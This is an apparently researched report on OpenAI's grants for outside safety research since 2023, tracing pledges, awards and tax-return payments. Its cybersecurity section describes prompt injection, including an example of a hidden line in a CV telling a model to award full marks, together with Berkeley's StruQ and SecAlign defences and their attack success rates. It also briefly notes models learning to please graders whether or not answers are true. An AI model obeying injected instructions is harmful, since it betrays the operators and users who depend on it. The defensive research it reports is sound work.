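# OpenAI's grants for outside AI safety research since 2023, and what became of them

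## How OpenAI funds outside safety research

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, trains large AI models and employs researchers to study how those models could go wrong. Since 2023 it has also offered funding to outside researchers, mostly university labs, nonprofits and graduate students. Some grants come in increments of $10,000, partly as free use of OpenAI's models. Its largest single contribution to an outside alignment fund was $7.5 million. The research topics range from controlling AI that is smarter than people to the effects of chatbots on mental health.

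OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for funding outsiders because they and large AI companies are suited to different work. A large company is better placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. Independent teams are better at theoretical and exploratory work that doesn't fit any one company's plans, and they may keep alternatives available in case today's dominant methods fail. But OpenAI often picks the outsiders itself, which is in tension with this argument.

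Announced funding may take years to reach recipients, or may never reach them. In this report, a pledge is a sum that OpenAI promises publicly, an award is a sum it assigns to a named recipient, and a payment is money that a record shows it handed over.

### Who pays

The money can come from a charity or from the business that the charity controls. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger models. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity, until then OpenAI Inc, had become the OpenAI Foundation, and that the business had become OpenAI Group PBC, a "public benefit corporation", which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant that brings more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after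 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the whole holding was worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025. None of that is cash, so it is a poor guide to how much the Foundation can give in a given year.

The charity was small for most of this period. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the business was formed, according to an Associated Press story on WTOP, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. It granted $7.6 million in 2024.

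The Foundation, a charity, appoints the company's whole board. Under the new structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also took seats on that board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. A Foundation grant therefore gives researchers less distance from OpenAI's commercial interests than the word "charity" suggests.

It still matters a good deal whether the charity or the company pays, because only the charity has to publish its grants. Every year it files a Form 990, the public tax return of a US charity, which includes a Schedule I listing the US organisations it gave money to, with amounts and purposes. The company publishes no equivalent. The charity's 2024 return lists the for-profit companies separately and reports no gift from any of them that year. Money that the company gave away directly would therefore not appear on the return.

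OpenAI's announcements often leave the payer unclear. In the post about the $7.5 million, the payer is simply "we".

### What the research is about

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A very capable model can still be badly aligned, for instance if it has learned to give answers that please its graders whether or not they are true.

The standard tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones.

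*Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's call for proposals for the best known of the programmes, starts from that dependence. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, human reviewers could not reliably judge whether it was safe to run. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for this problem and for the team that worked on it from July 2023 to May 2024. The call asked for work on several approaches to the problem, and their names recur in many of the later grants.

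Weak-to-strong generalization studies the problem by analogy, using a small model to represent human supervisors and a larger one to represent a superhuman system. Researchers train the small model on a task and have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They then train the larger model on those labels and measure how far it outperforms the small one.

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. For example, one model might list the likely bugs in another model's program, so that a person only has to check a dozen specific claims instead of the whole program.

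Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, while most testing covers only its answers. In its grant call, OpenAI asked whether this research could be used to build an "AI lie detector", which would flag a model that states one thing while representing another internally.

OpenAI's idea of safety has since widened. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the Foundation's work on "AI resilience", recalled in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment. He calls alignment critical but only one part of what is needed. His programme covers "AI model safety" alongside pandemic prevention, cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. A 2026 total for "safety" can therefore include much work that the 2023 calls for alignment research would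 not have covered, so adding up the years combines different kinds of work.

### What a dollar is worth in each form

Cash is the most flexible form of funding, mainly because it can pay people. A university normally keeps a share for overheads, but the rest can pay for a doctoral student, rented computers, or the use of any company's models. Recipients of cash grants do not always have to report back. The charity states on its 2024 return that it "may require" a written agreement or periodic reports, depending on the grantee and the size and type of the grant.

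API credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. Customers normally pay by the amount of text. If a lab would have spent $20,000 on those models anyway, a $100,000 credit saves it $20,000 and lets it run more experiments, including some it had not thought worth paying for. With $100,000 in cash, the lab could buy the same $20,000 of access and also pay most of a researcher's salary. The credit probably costs OpenAI less than its face value, since OpenAI supplies the service itself.

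The usefulness of API credits also depends on the research. A researcher testing whether a model can find flaws in software may need little else. But interpretability research requires access to a model's internal computations, which the API does not expose, so a smaller sum of money for running openly available models would be more useful for that work.

OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program with an offer of $1 million, in increments of $10,000, "in the form of API credits, direct funding and/or equivalents". Under that wording, it could have met the whole pledge without paying any cash.

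OpenAI's fellowships support individuals for a fixed time. The Superalignment Fellowship offered graduate students $150,000 each for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. That is generous for someone entering the field, but it does not fund a lab after the year ends. OpenAI's later Safety Fellowship lasts just under five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

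OpenAI can also pay into a fund that somebody else runs. It pledged $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This was roughly a fifth of the fund's total of over £27 million. The money is as useful to recipients as any other cash, and may be better, because they owe OpenAI nothing and did not have to please it. But once the money is pooled, nobody can tell which projects OpenAI's share paid for.

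### The programmes

The table lists the main programmes by launch date, with the sum OpenAI or the fund announced at the time. A dash marks a programme with no known total.

| Launch | Programme | Announced sum | Form of support | Who chooses recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Democratic Inputs to AI | $1 million (ten grants of $100,000) | Cash | OpenAI |
| June 2023 | Cybersecurity Grant Program | $1 million | API credits, cash or equivalents | OpenAI |
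| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million from all donors together | Contribution to a fund run by others | The fund's managers |
| December 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, jointly with Eric Schmidt | Grants and student fellowships | OpenAI |
| December 2023 | Grants for research on AI agents | $10,000 to $100,000 per grant | Grants | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | AI and mental health grants | Up to $2 million | Grants | OpenAI |
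| February 2026 | The Alignment Project | $7.5 million from OpenAI | Contribution to a fund run by others | UK AI Security Institute |
| March 2026 | AI Resilience programme | A share of a $1 billion plan | Grants | OpenAI Foundation |
| April 2026 | Safety Fellowship | — | Fellowship | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Research network on AI and children | $2 million | Contribution to a network run by others | Not stated at launch |

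Some of the sums in the table include other donors' money or cover causes besides safety research. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a partner in the Fast Grants, and OpenAI did not state at launch how much of the $10 million came from him. The AI Safety Fund's total combines money from several companies and philanthropists. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) dates the $1 billion to 24 March. That sum covers medical research and other causes as well as resilience, and it follows a looser $25 billion pledge from the previous October. The table leaves out the Foundation's community grants, such as the $40.5 million it announced in December 2025 for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, because they do not pay for safety research.

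The last column bears on independence. For the mental health grants, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) describes a review by the company's own experts. They may know the subject very well, but they work for the company whose products the applicants want to study. For the Alignment Project, OpenAI says that it has no influence on selection and that its money only lets the fund support more of the proposals reviewers had already vetted. The children's research network has a protection that applies after selection. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will be made public even if they are negative or inconclusive.

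### How to tell whether OpenAI followed through

For each programme, readers need to know whether OpenAI paid the money, who received it and for what work, what the recipients published, and whether OpenAI renewed the programme or kept any other promises of support. No single record contains all of this information.

Tax returns are the best evidence of payment, because an officer signs them under penalty of perjury and they report the total as "grants and similar amounts paid", rather than promised. Nobody audited the charity's 2024 accounts, though an outside accountant compiled or reviewed them. The returns give little detail, however. The 2024 return lists a "Superalignment Research Grant" to Carnegie Mellon University but no researcher or project. When the charity contributes to another organisation's fund, it lists that organisation and not the labs that eventually received the money.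 A single year's return also doesn't show the full size of a longer award. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $333,333 in each of 2023 and 2024, which looks like two instalments of a million dollars over three years, though neither return confirms it.

The charity's returns don't name every recipient. On the 2023 return, OpenAI reported $288,000 to four foreign organisations, identified only as "AI Research" in Europe or East Asia, and $106,000 to one unnamed individual in the United States. OpenAI need not list organisations that received $5,000 or less. Altman also didn't sign the 2024 return until 17 November 2025, so a grant from January 2024 could go unreported for 22 months.

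Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told the Associated Press in the story WTOP carried that people focus on the financial side. He considers it equally important whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders envisioned, which is hard to judge from tax forms.

University announcements fill some of the gaps in the returns. They usually name the professor and describe the project, and often give the amount. But universities publish them when the grant is awarded, and seldom report later that the last instalment arrived or that the project changed direction. Small grants and grants to people outside universities may get no announcement.

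The most direct evidence of what the grants produced is the acknowledgments in research papers, which name the funders. An acknowledgment links OpenAI's support to a particular piece of work and sometimes shows whether the support was cash or credits, but it rarely gives the amount. Many papers list several funders, so it is hard to know whether the work would have happened without OpenAI. A failed project may leave no paper, and some grants may produce software or data instead. The Cybersecurity Grant Program gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their work, so a code repository could count as a result of that program.

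It is harder to tell whether a programme has been renewed, because companies seldom announce that one has ended. The signs are indirect, such as a second call for proposals, a new round of recipients, or an application page that closes and never reopens.

The charity's 2023 and 2024 returns do not list the Cybersecurity Grant Program. The programme's smallest grant was $10,000, above the $5,000 reporting threshold, so the charity probably paid no US organisation in cash under it in those years. The company may still have made grants in cash or credits, which would not appear in the charity's returns.

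## Grants for public input, ethics and AI agents, 2023–2024

OpenAI's first grant programme of 2023 dealt with who should choose the values that AI models follow. Most alignment researchers work instead on making a model follow the values its developers choose. *Democratic inputs to AI*, which OpenAI published on 25 May 2023, offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design a democratic way of setting rules for AI systems, within the limits of the law. The $1 million was to come from OpenAI's charity.

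OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide through a transparent procedure. It gave applicants a list of disputed questions on which to test such a process, such as when an assistant should give medical or legal advice and whom an image generator should depict when a user asks for "a CEO". OpenAI cared more about the methods than the answers, and the experiments were not binding, "at least for now".

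Applicants had until 24 June. Each winning team then had about three months to build a prototype, test it on at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October. It also had to release its code under an open-source licence.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and chose ten teams, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance made the selection together, looking for a mix of backgrounds and approaches. The winning teams had members from 12 countries. The call had also asked for protection against trolls and fake accounts, room for minority opinions and, preferably, methods that could run online with large numbers of people. OpenAI accepted that working online would lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

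OpenAI's *democratic inputs*, the index to the teams' code and reports, shows that the projects differed a great deal. The Generative Social Choice team condensed thousands of words of free-text opinion into a short list of statements, with a mathematical guarantee that the list represented participants fairly. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, linked online discussions to offline ones. *Case Law for AI Policy* collected example cases for people to reason from, much as judges use precedents.

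### Interviewing people about their values

The Institute for Meaning Alignment, a nonprofit, started from the complaint that surveys of "values" mostly collect slogans. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested the institute's alternative on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. They thank the OpenAI programme for its support in the paper's acknowledgements.

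Each participant picked one of three contentious requests that a user might make to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good the rule protected, or about a time when the participant had lived by it. It kept asking questions until it could write a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when making that kind of choice. One participant's criterion was whether ChatGPT could encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. About 97% of participants got a card.

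GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for that type of situation only. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The team used PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to find the winning values. Suppose some people judge value A wiser than value B, and others judge value D wiser than A. PageRank passes some of the first group's support on to D, while an ordinary count would credit it only to A.

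In the abortion case, the researchers found 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion. Those participants most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order as the researchers added more votes but slipped slightly in a simple count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can move values backed by relevant experience up the ranking without anyone naming the experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it rests on one value that came up in about 13 conversations.

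Of the participants, 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. The graph may not fully reflect what they thought beforehand, because GPT-4 interviewed them, worded their values, and wrote stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and they had not yet trained a model on the graph to see how it would behave. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends the moral graph, but describes building such theories into AI systems and institutions as the main challenge ahead.

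Ryan Lowe, one of the project's three authors, did most of his work on it while he was a researcher at OpenAI.

### Voting on how a model should describe politics

Tanusree Sharma led Inclusive.AI as part of her doctorate at the University of Illinois. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2023) announced a one-year grant of $110,000 to involve underserved groups, including teenagers and older adults, in decisions about AI. The team built a platform modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online group whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain.

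Sharma, Potter and colleagues tested the platform with 114 people in the United States (*Aligning AI with Public Values*, 2024). Participants discussed GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, first with a chatbot and then with one another. They then had 48 hours to vote on how future models should handle such videos.

The researchers split the participants into four groups to compare weighted and quadratic voting. Under weighted voting, people spread their tokens over the options as they liked. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so four tokens give two votes and nine give three. People can still show strong preferences, but each additional vote for an option takes more tokens than the last. In two of the groups everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other two a fifth of the participants held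 80% of them.

"Provide more specific facts" came first under all four arrangements, with an average of 33% to 43% of each person's tokens. Keeping the model as it was got 8% to 14%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but the effect seems modest here because the same option won in every group. Each group had only about 30 people, and their choices varied widely. The arrangements more clearly affected how people saw the process, since those with equal voting power rated it higher for political equality.

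All the participants were between 18 and 54, so the experiment could not show whether the platform works for the teenagers and older adults it was meant to reach. Some people in the debate experiment doubted that developers would ever act on their votes. Penn State, where Sharma became an assistant professor, reports that grant-funded work on Inclusive.AI later appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*, and that the collaborators included people from OpenAI.

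### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI published its own account of the programme on 16 January 2024, along with the teams' code. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so the results of a single consultation could soon be out of date. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious trouble reaching people with limited access to digital technology. Rappler's team found that speech recognition tools, including OpenAI's Whisper, worked poorly for Tagalog and other Philippine languages. OpenAI's preference for online methods probably made some of these problems worse.

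Collective Dialogues looked for policies that opposing groups could both support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The figures show that such policies exist, but they are weak evidence of how much Americans agree in general, because the process was designed to find agreement. Every session also had a few people who strongly opposed stopping AI assistants from answering certain questions, and a majority vote overruled them.

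*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on the programme by outside researchers, praises the "variety and ingenuity" of the processes that the teams tried.

OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into OpenAI's models. The team would also keep working with the grant teams and run pilots that used their prototypes to steer models.

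The first task eventually led to pilot studies. In February 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described broad public input as still an aim for later versions, but reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had begun. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave the results that August. Tyna Eloundou, who had co-written the January 2024 report, was one of its main contributors.

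About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, though its earlier training on human preference data may have raised that figure. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After internal review, it adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

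Public input reached the rules for OpenAI's models, but the exercise fell well short of the democratic process OpenAI had described in 2023. Participants judged the answers individually, without deliberating, and OpenAI's staff decided what to change. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the people whose views had prompted them. The company acknowledged these limits and called the work an early-stage experiment.

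There is less evidence of the promised pilots. OpenAI's August 2025 account of its method does not describe using any grant team's prototype. An index that checked the repository where OpenAI shared the teams' code in January 2025 found that it was last updated on 5 March 2024, seven weeks after the promise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still names collective alignment, the broader idea behind the pilots, as a form of public feedback the company is investing in.

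### The charity's payments in 2023

The programme's money is much easier to trace than its influence. On its 2023 return, OpenAI listed every grant the charity paid that year, all in cash. The table's last column matches payments to the ten Democratic Inputs projects wherever the recipient or its team makes the link clear.

| Recipient | Paid in 2023 | Purpose on the return | Democratic Inputs project |
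|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | $395,000 | Ethics and journalism | — |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI safety | — |
| Duke University | $333,333 | Research on AI morality | — |
| Operation Hope | $250,000 | Research on AI and economic opportunity | — |
| Harvard College | $110,000 | Democratic AI inputs | Generative Social Choice |
| University of Illinois Foundation | $110,000 | Inclusive.AI gifts | Inclusive.AI |
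| University of Michigan | $110,000 | Democratic AI processes | Ubuntu-AI |
| Unnamed organisation, Europe | $110,000 | AI research | Not identified |
| University of Washington | $108,000 | Democratic AI inputs | Case Law for AI Policy |
| Energize AI | $106,000 | Democratic AI inputs | Aligned |
| Unnamed individual, United States | $106,000 | Research grants for AI systems | Not identified |
| Institute for Meaning Alignment | $104,000 | Democratic fine-tuning | Democratic Fine-Tuning |
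| Unnamed organisation, East Asia | $104,000 | AI research | Not identified |
| AI to Benefit People | $100,000 | Democratic AI inputs | Not identified |
| Khan Academy | $100,000 | Khanmigo for school districts | — |
| Unnamed organisation, Europe | $72,000 | AI research | Not identified |
| Creative Commons | $50,000 | Research support | — |
| Unnamed individual, East Asia | $38,046 | Democratic AI inputs | Not identified |
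| Unnamed organisation, East Asia | $2,000 | AI research | Not identified |
| **Total** | **$2,641,712** | | |

Six of the ten teams match a named American recipient. Three others worked wholly or partly abroad. They were the mainly Dutch team behind Deliberation at Scale, Recursive Public, a collaboration between London's Chatham House and Taiwan's vTaiwan network, and Rappler. The five payments to Europe and East Asia total $326,046, or about $109,000 for each of these three teams, as one would expect if the money went to them. OpenAI's note on how it monitors foreign grants mentions only experiments in democratic processes, which also suggests this match.

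The remaining grantee, Collective Dialogues, could be behind either the $100,000 paid to AI to Benefit People or the $106,000 paid to the unnamed American. If the foreign payments all belong to the programme, the charity spent at least $1.07 million on it, or $1.18 million if the unnamed American was also a grantee. Either way, OpenAI slightly exceeded its $1 million pledge. The return includes no reason for the extra, but Illinois had announced its $110,000 by August 2023, so at least one team knew of the larger sum by then.

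The evidence for these payments is a little stronger than for 2024, because an independent accountant audited consolidated accounts that included the charity. But the list covers only part of OpenAI's giving. On the same return, OpenAI says its for-profit companies gave more than $15 million in grants and API credits during 2023, nearly six times what the charity paid. It does not name the recipients or separate the cash from the credits.

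### Duke University and AI morality

The charity was funding Duke before OpenAI launched any of these programmes. Kindora, a database of grant-makers that dates OpenAI's returns a year late, lists a $333,333 grant to Duke in 2022 for "Research Support". The only other grant that year was $30,000 to NYX Arts, a San Francisco company, for community engagement on the impact of AI. The two grants add up to $363,333, the 2022 total that OpenAI gives on the following year's return.

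Duke received another $333,333 in 2023, this time for "Research AI Morality". As with the Center for AI Safety, the sums look like instalments of a three-year, $1 million award, but the 2024 return lists nothing for Duke. A third instalment may have come later or from the company, or there may never have been one. The returns confirm $666,666 in payments but list no professor, project or publication, so they don't show what Duke produced with the money.

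### The call for research on AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, for instance by browsing the web or running code, without a person directing each step. In December 2023 OpenAI invited proposals for research on how to govern such systems, offering grants of $10,000 to $100,000.

The charity's returns show no payment labelled as part of this programme. None of the 2023 grants mentions agents, nor do any of the 2024 grants that Kindora lists, which add up to $7.61 million, the total the charity reported for that year. The smallest grant on offer was above the $5,000 reporting threshold. The charity may have paid some grants under another label, such as "Superalignment Research Grant", or the company may have paid them itself, in cash or in credits. In either case, the tax record does not show who received the programme's grants.

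## The Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023–2026

OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, shortly after the call for democratic inputs, and was still inviting applications in April 2026. Over that time the programme changed from a small research fund into a way to give security teams access to OpenAI's models.

People could apply at any time for credits or cash from the $1 million fund. OpenAI strongly preferred practical tools and methods for defenders, and would not consider "offensive" projects, meaning work on breaking into systems. It suggested projects such as finding and patching flaws in source code, setting up decoy systems to trap attackers, and helping developers move old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors.

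OpenAI also expected grantees to share their work for the greatest public benefit. It argued that defenders have the advantage of being able to coordinate, in response to an old saying in the field that defenders have to be right every time while an attacker only has to be right once. A tool does little to help defenders coordinate if only its inventor uses it.

Grantees dealt with the company and not the charity, which is probably why the charity's tax returns list no cybersecurity grants. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) direct legal notices to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which runs the business. Grantees could spend an award only on the approved project, and could not sell their credits or exchange them for cash. They kept the intellectual property in their proposals, but OpenAI could use their names and project descriptions in its promotional material. The terms did not require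 grantees to publish results or report back, so sharing depended on OpenAI choosing people who intended to share.

### Applications and awards

The programme received far more applications than it could fund with $1 million. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported over 600 applications after one year. By March 2025 the company had reviewed more than a thousand and funded 28 projects, an acceptance rate of under 3%, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

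If OpenAI spent the full $1 million on those 28 projects, the average award was about $36,000. That would pay for a good deal of model use or part of a doctoral student's year, but not for a research group. OpenAI has not published the size of any of the awards or said how much was cash and how much was credits, so the total could be well under $1 million or above it.

In June 2024 OpenAI named eight recipients, describing them as "a few" of the projects it had supported. Five were university labs, two were companies and one was an individual. The March 2025 update gave a total of 28 but no names, so OpenAI's two progress reports leave at least 20 recipients unidentified.

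### Berkeley's defence against prompt injection

The best documented of the eight projects is the work on prompt injection by David Wagner's security lab at the University of California, Berkeley. In this kind of attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a model is given to process. If a company uses a model to score CVs against a job description, for example, an applicant could add a line in tiny type telling the model to award full marks. The model may well follow that line, because it receives the company's instruction and the CV as one continuous piece of text.

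*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an old flaw in the telephone network. Early payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a tone down the same channel as the caller's voice, so anyone who could imitate the tone could make free calls. A toy whistle from a cereal box had the right pitch. Phone companies fixed the problem by moving control signals to a separate channel. StruQ, short for "structured queries", applies the same idea to language models by having the developer supply the instruction and the data separately.

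A front-end program puts the instructions and the data into a fixed template, using reserved symbols to mark where each begins. It also deletes any of those symbols that appear in the data, repeating until none are left, so an attacker can't use the real symbols to fake the start of a new instruction.

A model still has to learn what the symbols mean, so the researchers changed its training too. Ordinary instruction tuning uses examples made up of an instruction *p*, some data *d* and a good response *r*. It teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear. Chen and colleagues kept half of these examples as they were. In most of the others, they took a second instruction *p′* and its data *d′* from elsewhere in the collection and added them to the data:

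(*p*, *d* + *p′* + *d′*) → *r*

The plus signs mean that the texts follow one another. The correct response is still *r*, the answer to the original instruction, so the model learns to ignore *p′*. Since both instructions come from the same collection, the model can't distinguish them by style or subject and has to rely on position. Half of the altered examples also included a fake answer before *p′*, to prepare the model for attacks that make the first task look finished. The method takes little work because nobody has to write malicious examples by hand.

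The researchers tested StruQ on two small, openly available models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran each attack on 208 tasks, usually with a hidden instruction to print a set phrase, and counted how often the model printed it. To measure usefulness, they gave the models ordinary requests and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Test | Llama before | Llama with StruQ | Mistral before | Mistral with StruQ |
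|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate of any handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attacks that another language model wrote for each task | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attacks optimised using the model's internal computations | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |
| Usefulness: answers GPT-4 preferred to the older model's | 67.2% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

StruQ almost eliminated the handwritten attacks with little or no loss of usefulness. Simpler defences did much worse. When the researchers told Llama not to obey instructions in the data, the strongest handwritten attack still worked 83% of the time. Repeating the original instruction after the data brought this down to 39%.

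The optimised attacks still worked 58% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because such attacks adapt to each task, while the injected instructions in StruQ's training were unrelated to the task. That rate is close to a worst case, since the attacker needs access to the model's internal computations and over 100 times as much computing as for the handwritten attacks. Few people could attack a closed commercial model that way. StruQ also protects only software in which a developer can separate instructions from data, so it doesn't suit ordinary chatbots, whose users mix the two.

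Sizhe Chen and Wagner soon improved on StruQ with colleagues at Meta. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that StruQ's training doesn't do enough to make the attacker's desired response unlikely. It minimises −log P(*r* | *x*), where *r* is the proper response and *x* is the whole input, including the injected instruction. This makes *r* more likely, but a language model has so many possible responses that the one the attacker wants can stay quite likely too. SecAlign shows the model both responses and trains it to prefer the proper one. This cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to zero and of optimised attacks mostly to below 10%, less than a quarter of the rate against StruQ.

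That lead didn't last long either. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes attacks that break defences of this type. Such training can make prompt injection harder, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone when a model can take damaging actions.

OpenAI helped pay for StruQ, though its share is unknown. In their acknowledgments, Chen and colleagues thank OpenAI and eight other backers, including the National Science Foundation, Google and the Department of Homeland Security, but they don't name the grant programme. They could instead be referring to the $950,000 that Berkeley received from OpenAI's charity in 2024 for Superalignment research. The cybersecurity programme is much more likely, because OpenAI's June 2024 update lists the Berkeley lab's work on prompt injection among the programme's grants. There is no similar evidence that the programme paid for SecAlign.

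API credits could have paid for using GPT-4 as a judge in these experiments, but not for retraining Llama and Mistral, which was the core of the work. The lab needed computers, or cash to rent them, to do the retraining.

Some months after the first version of StruQ, other researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions into several levels by source. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of their own idea, and OpenAI used it in its commercial model GPT-4o mini. OpenAI thus adopted the general approach it had helped to fund, though the grant may not have been the reason, because several groups were working on similar defences at the time.

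### The other named projects

CoGuard, a start-up in Ontario, is the only one of the eight with a public payment date. It sells software that looks for misconfigured settings, such as one that exposes private data. Such tools compare a system's settings with a list of rules that somebody has to update as products change. CoGuard used its grant to test whether OpenAI's models could propose new rules and maintain the old ones.

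Albert Heinle, CoGuard's co-founder, told BetaKit (*CoGuard received funding from OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*) that OpenAI accepted the company in December 2023 and paid it in February 2024. He declined to disclose the amount. He called the project successful but gave no figures, such as how many of the proposed rules were correct. Because he co-founded the company, his word is weak evidence that the research succeeded. Any improvement to CoGuard's own rules would mainly help its customers.

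Mithril Security worked on protecting the data people send to an AI company, which the company's administrators can normally see. It built a prototype that runs models inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even its operators are not supposed to be able to see into. The design uses Trusted Platform Modules, chips that record which software a machine has loaded and sign the record. A customer can check the signature before sending anything. The chip only confirms which software is running, so the protection also depends on how well that software keeps administrators out. According to OpenAI, Mithril released its code publicly along with a paper on the architecture. The project was close to what the 2023 call had asked for, which was open work on confidential computing on the chips that run AI.

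Adam Breuer's lab at Dartmouth College studied how to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients' scans, for example, someone who can query the model many times may be able to recover something close to an original scan. One standard defence adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence, but this tends to make the model less accurate. Other defences slow training. Breuer's group was looking for techniques that avoid both problems.

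At the University of California, Santa Cruz, Alvaro Cardenas's group explored agents that respond to network intruders without human intervention. Researchers have usually trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on a simulated network and earns rewards for good outcomes. The agent can become skilled at defending that network and still do badly on an unfamiliar one. A general language model hasn't been trained this way, but it can process written alerts and has some information about many kinds of system. The group planned to compare the two approaches and then combine them.

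Two of the grants show how hard it is to separate defence from offence. Researchers at Boston University were trying to improve language models' ability to find and fix vulnerabilities in code. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was automating red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The team also studied how AI agents perform in capture-the-flag contests, where players search for flaws in a controlled environment. Many of the same skills would also help a criminal, so OpenAI's ban on offensive projects seems to have depended more on an applicant's purpose than on the technique.

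OpenAI's update describes what the Dartmouth, Santa Cruz, Boston and MIT researchers were trying to do, but not what they found. It is good evidence that OpenAI funded the kind of work it had announced, but not of whether that work succeeded.

The last of the eight, Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, created a workshop and a free starter kit to teach journalists, students and investigators, especially those who investigate atrocities, how to use language models. This was not research in the usual sense, but it fitted the programme's aim of helping defenders.

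### From research grants to model access

By June 2024, OpenAI had also given free ChatGPT Plus accounts to many people in cybersecurity, alongside the grants. It planned to offer the business versions of ChatGPT too, starting with Uganda's research and education network.

In March 2025 OpenAI invited proposals on a wider range of subjects. Its priorities were patching software, protecting private training data, detecting sophisticated intruders, connecting AI reliably to security tools, and making AI agents harder to attack. The attention to agents was newer, but patching had been on the 2023 list and Breuer already had a grant for work on training data.

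OpenAI also introduced microgrants, which consist entirely of API credits and are meant for quick prototypes. It did not announce their size or number. They count as research funding because they fund experiments. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* required applicants to choose between a full research grant and credits alone, and to explain what they could do with different amounts of money. OpenAI also refers on the form to "thousands of applications in previous rounds", well above the figure it had published in March 2025.

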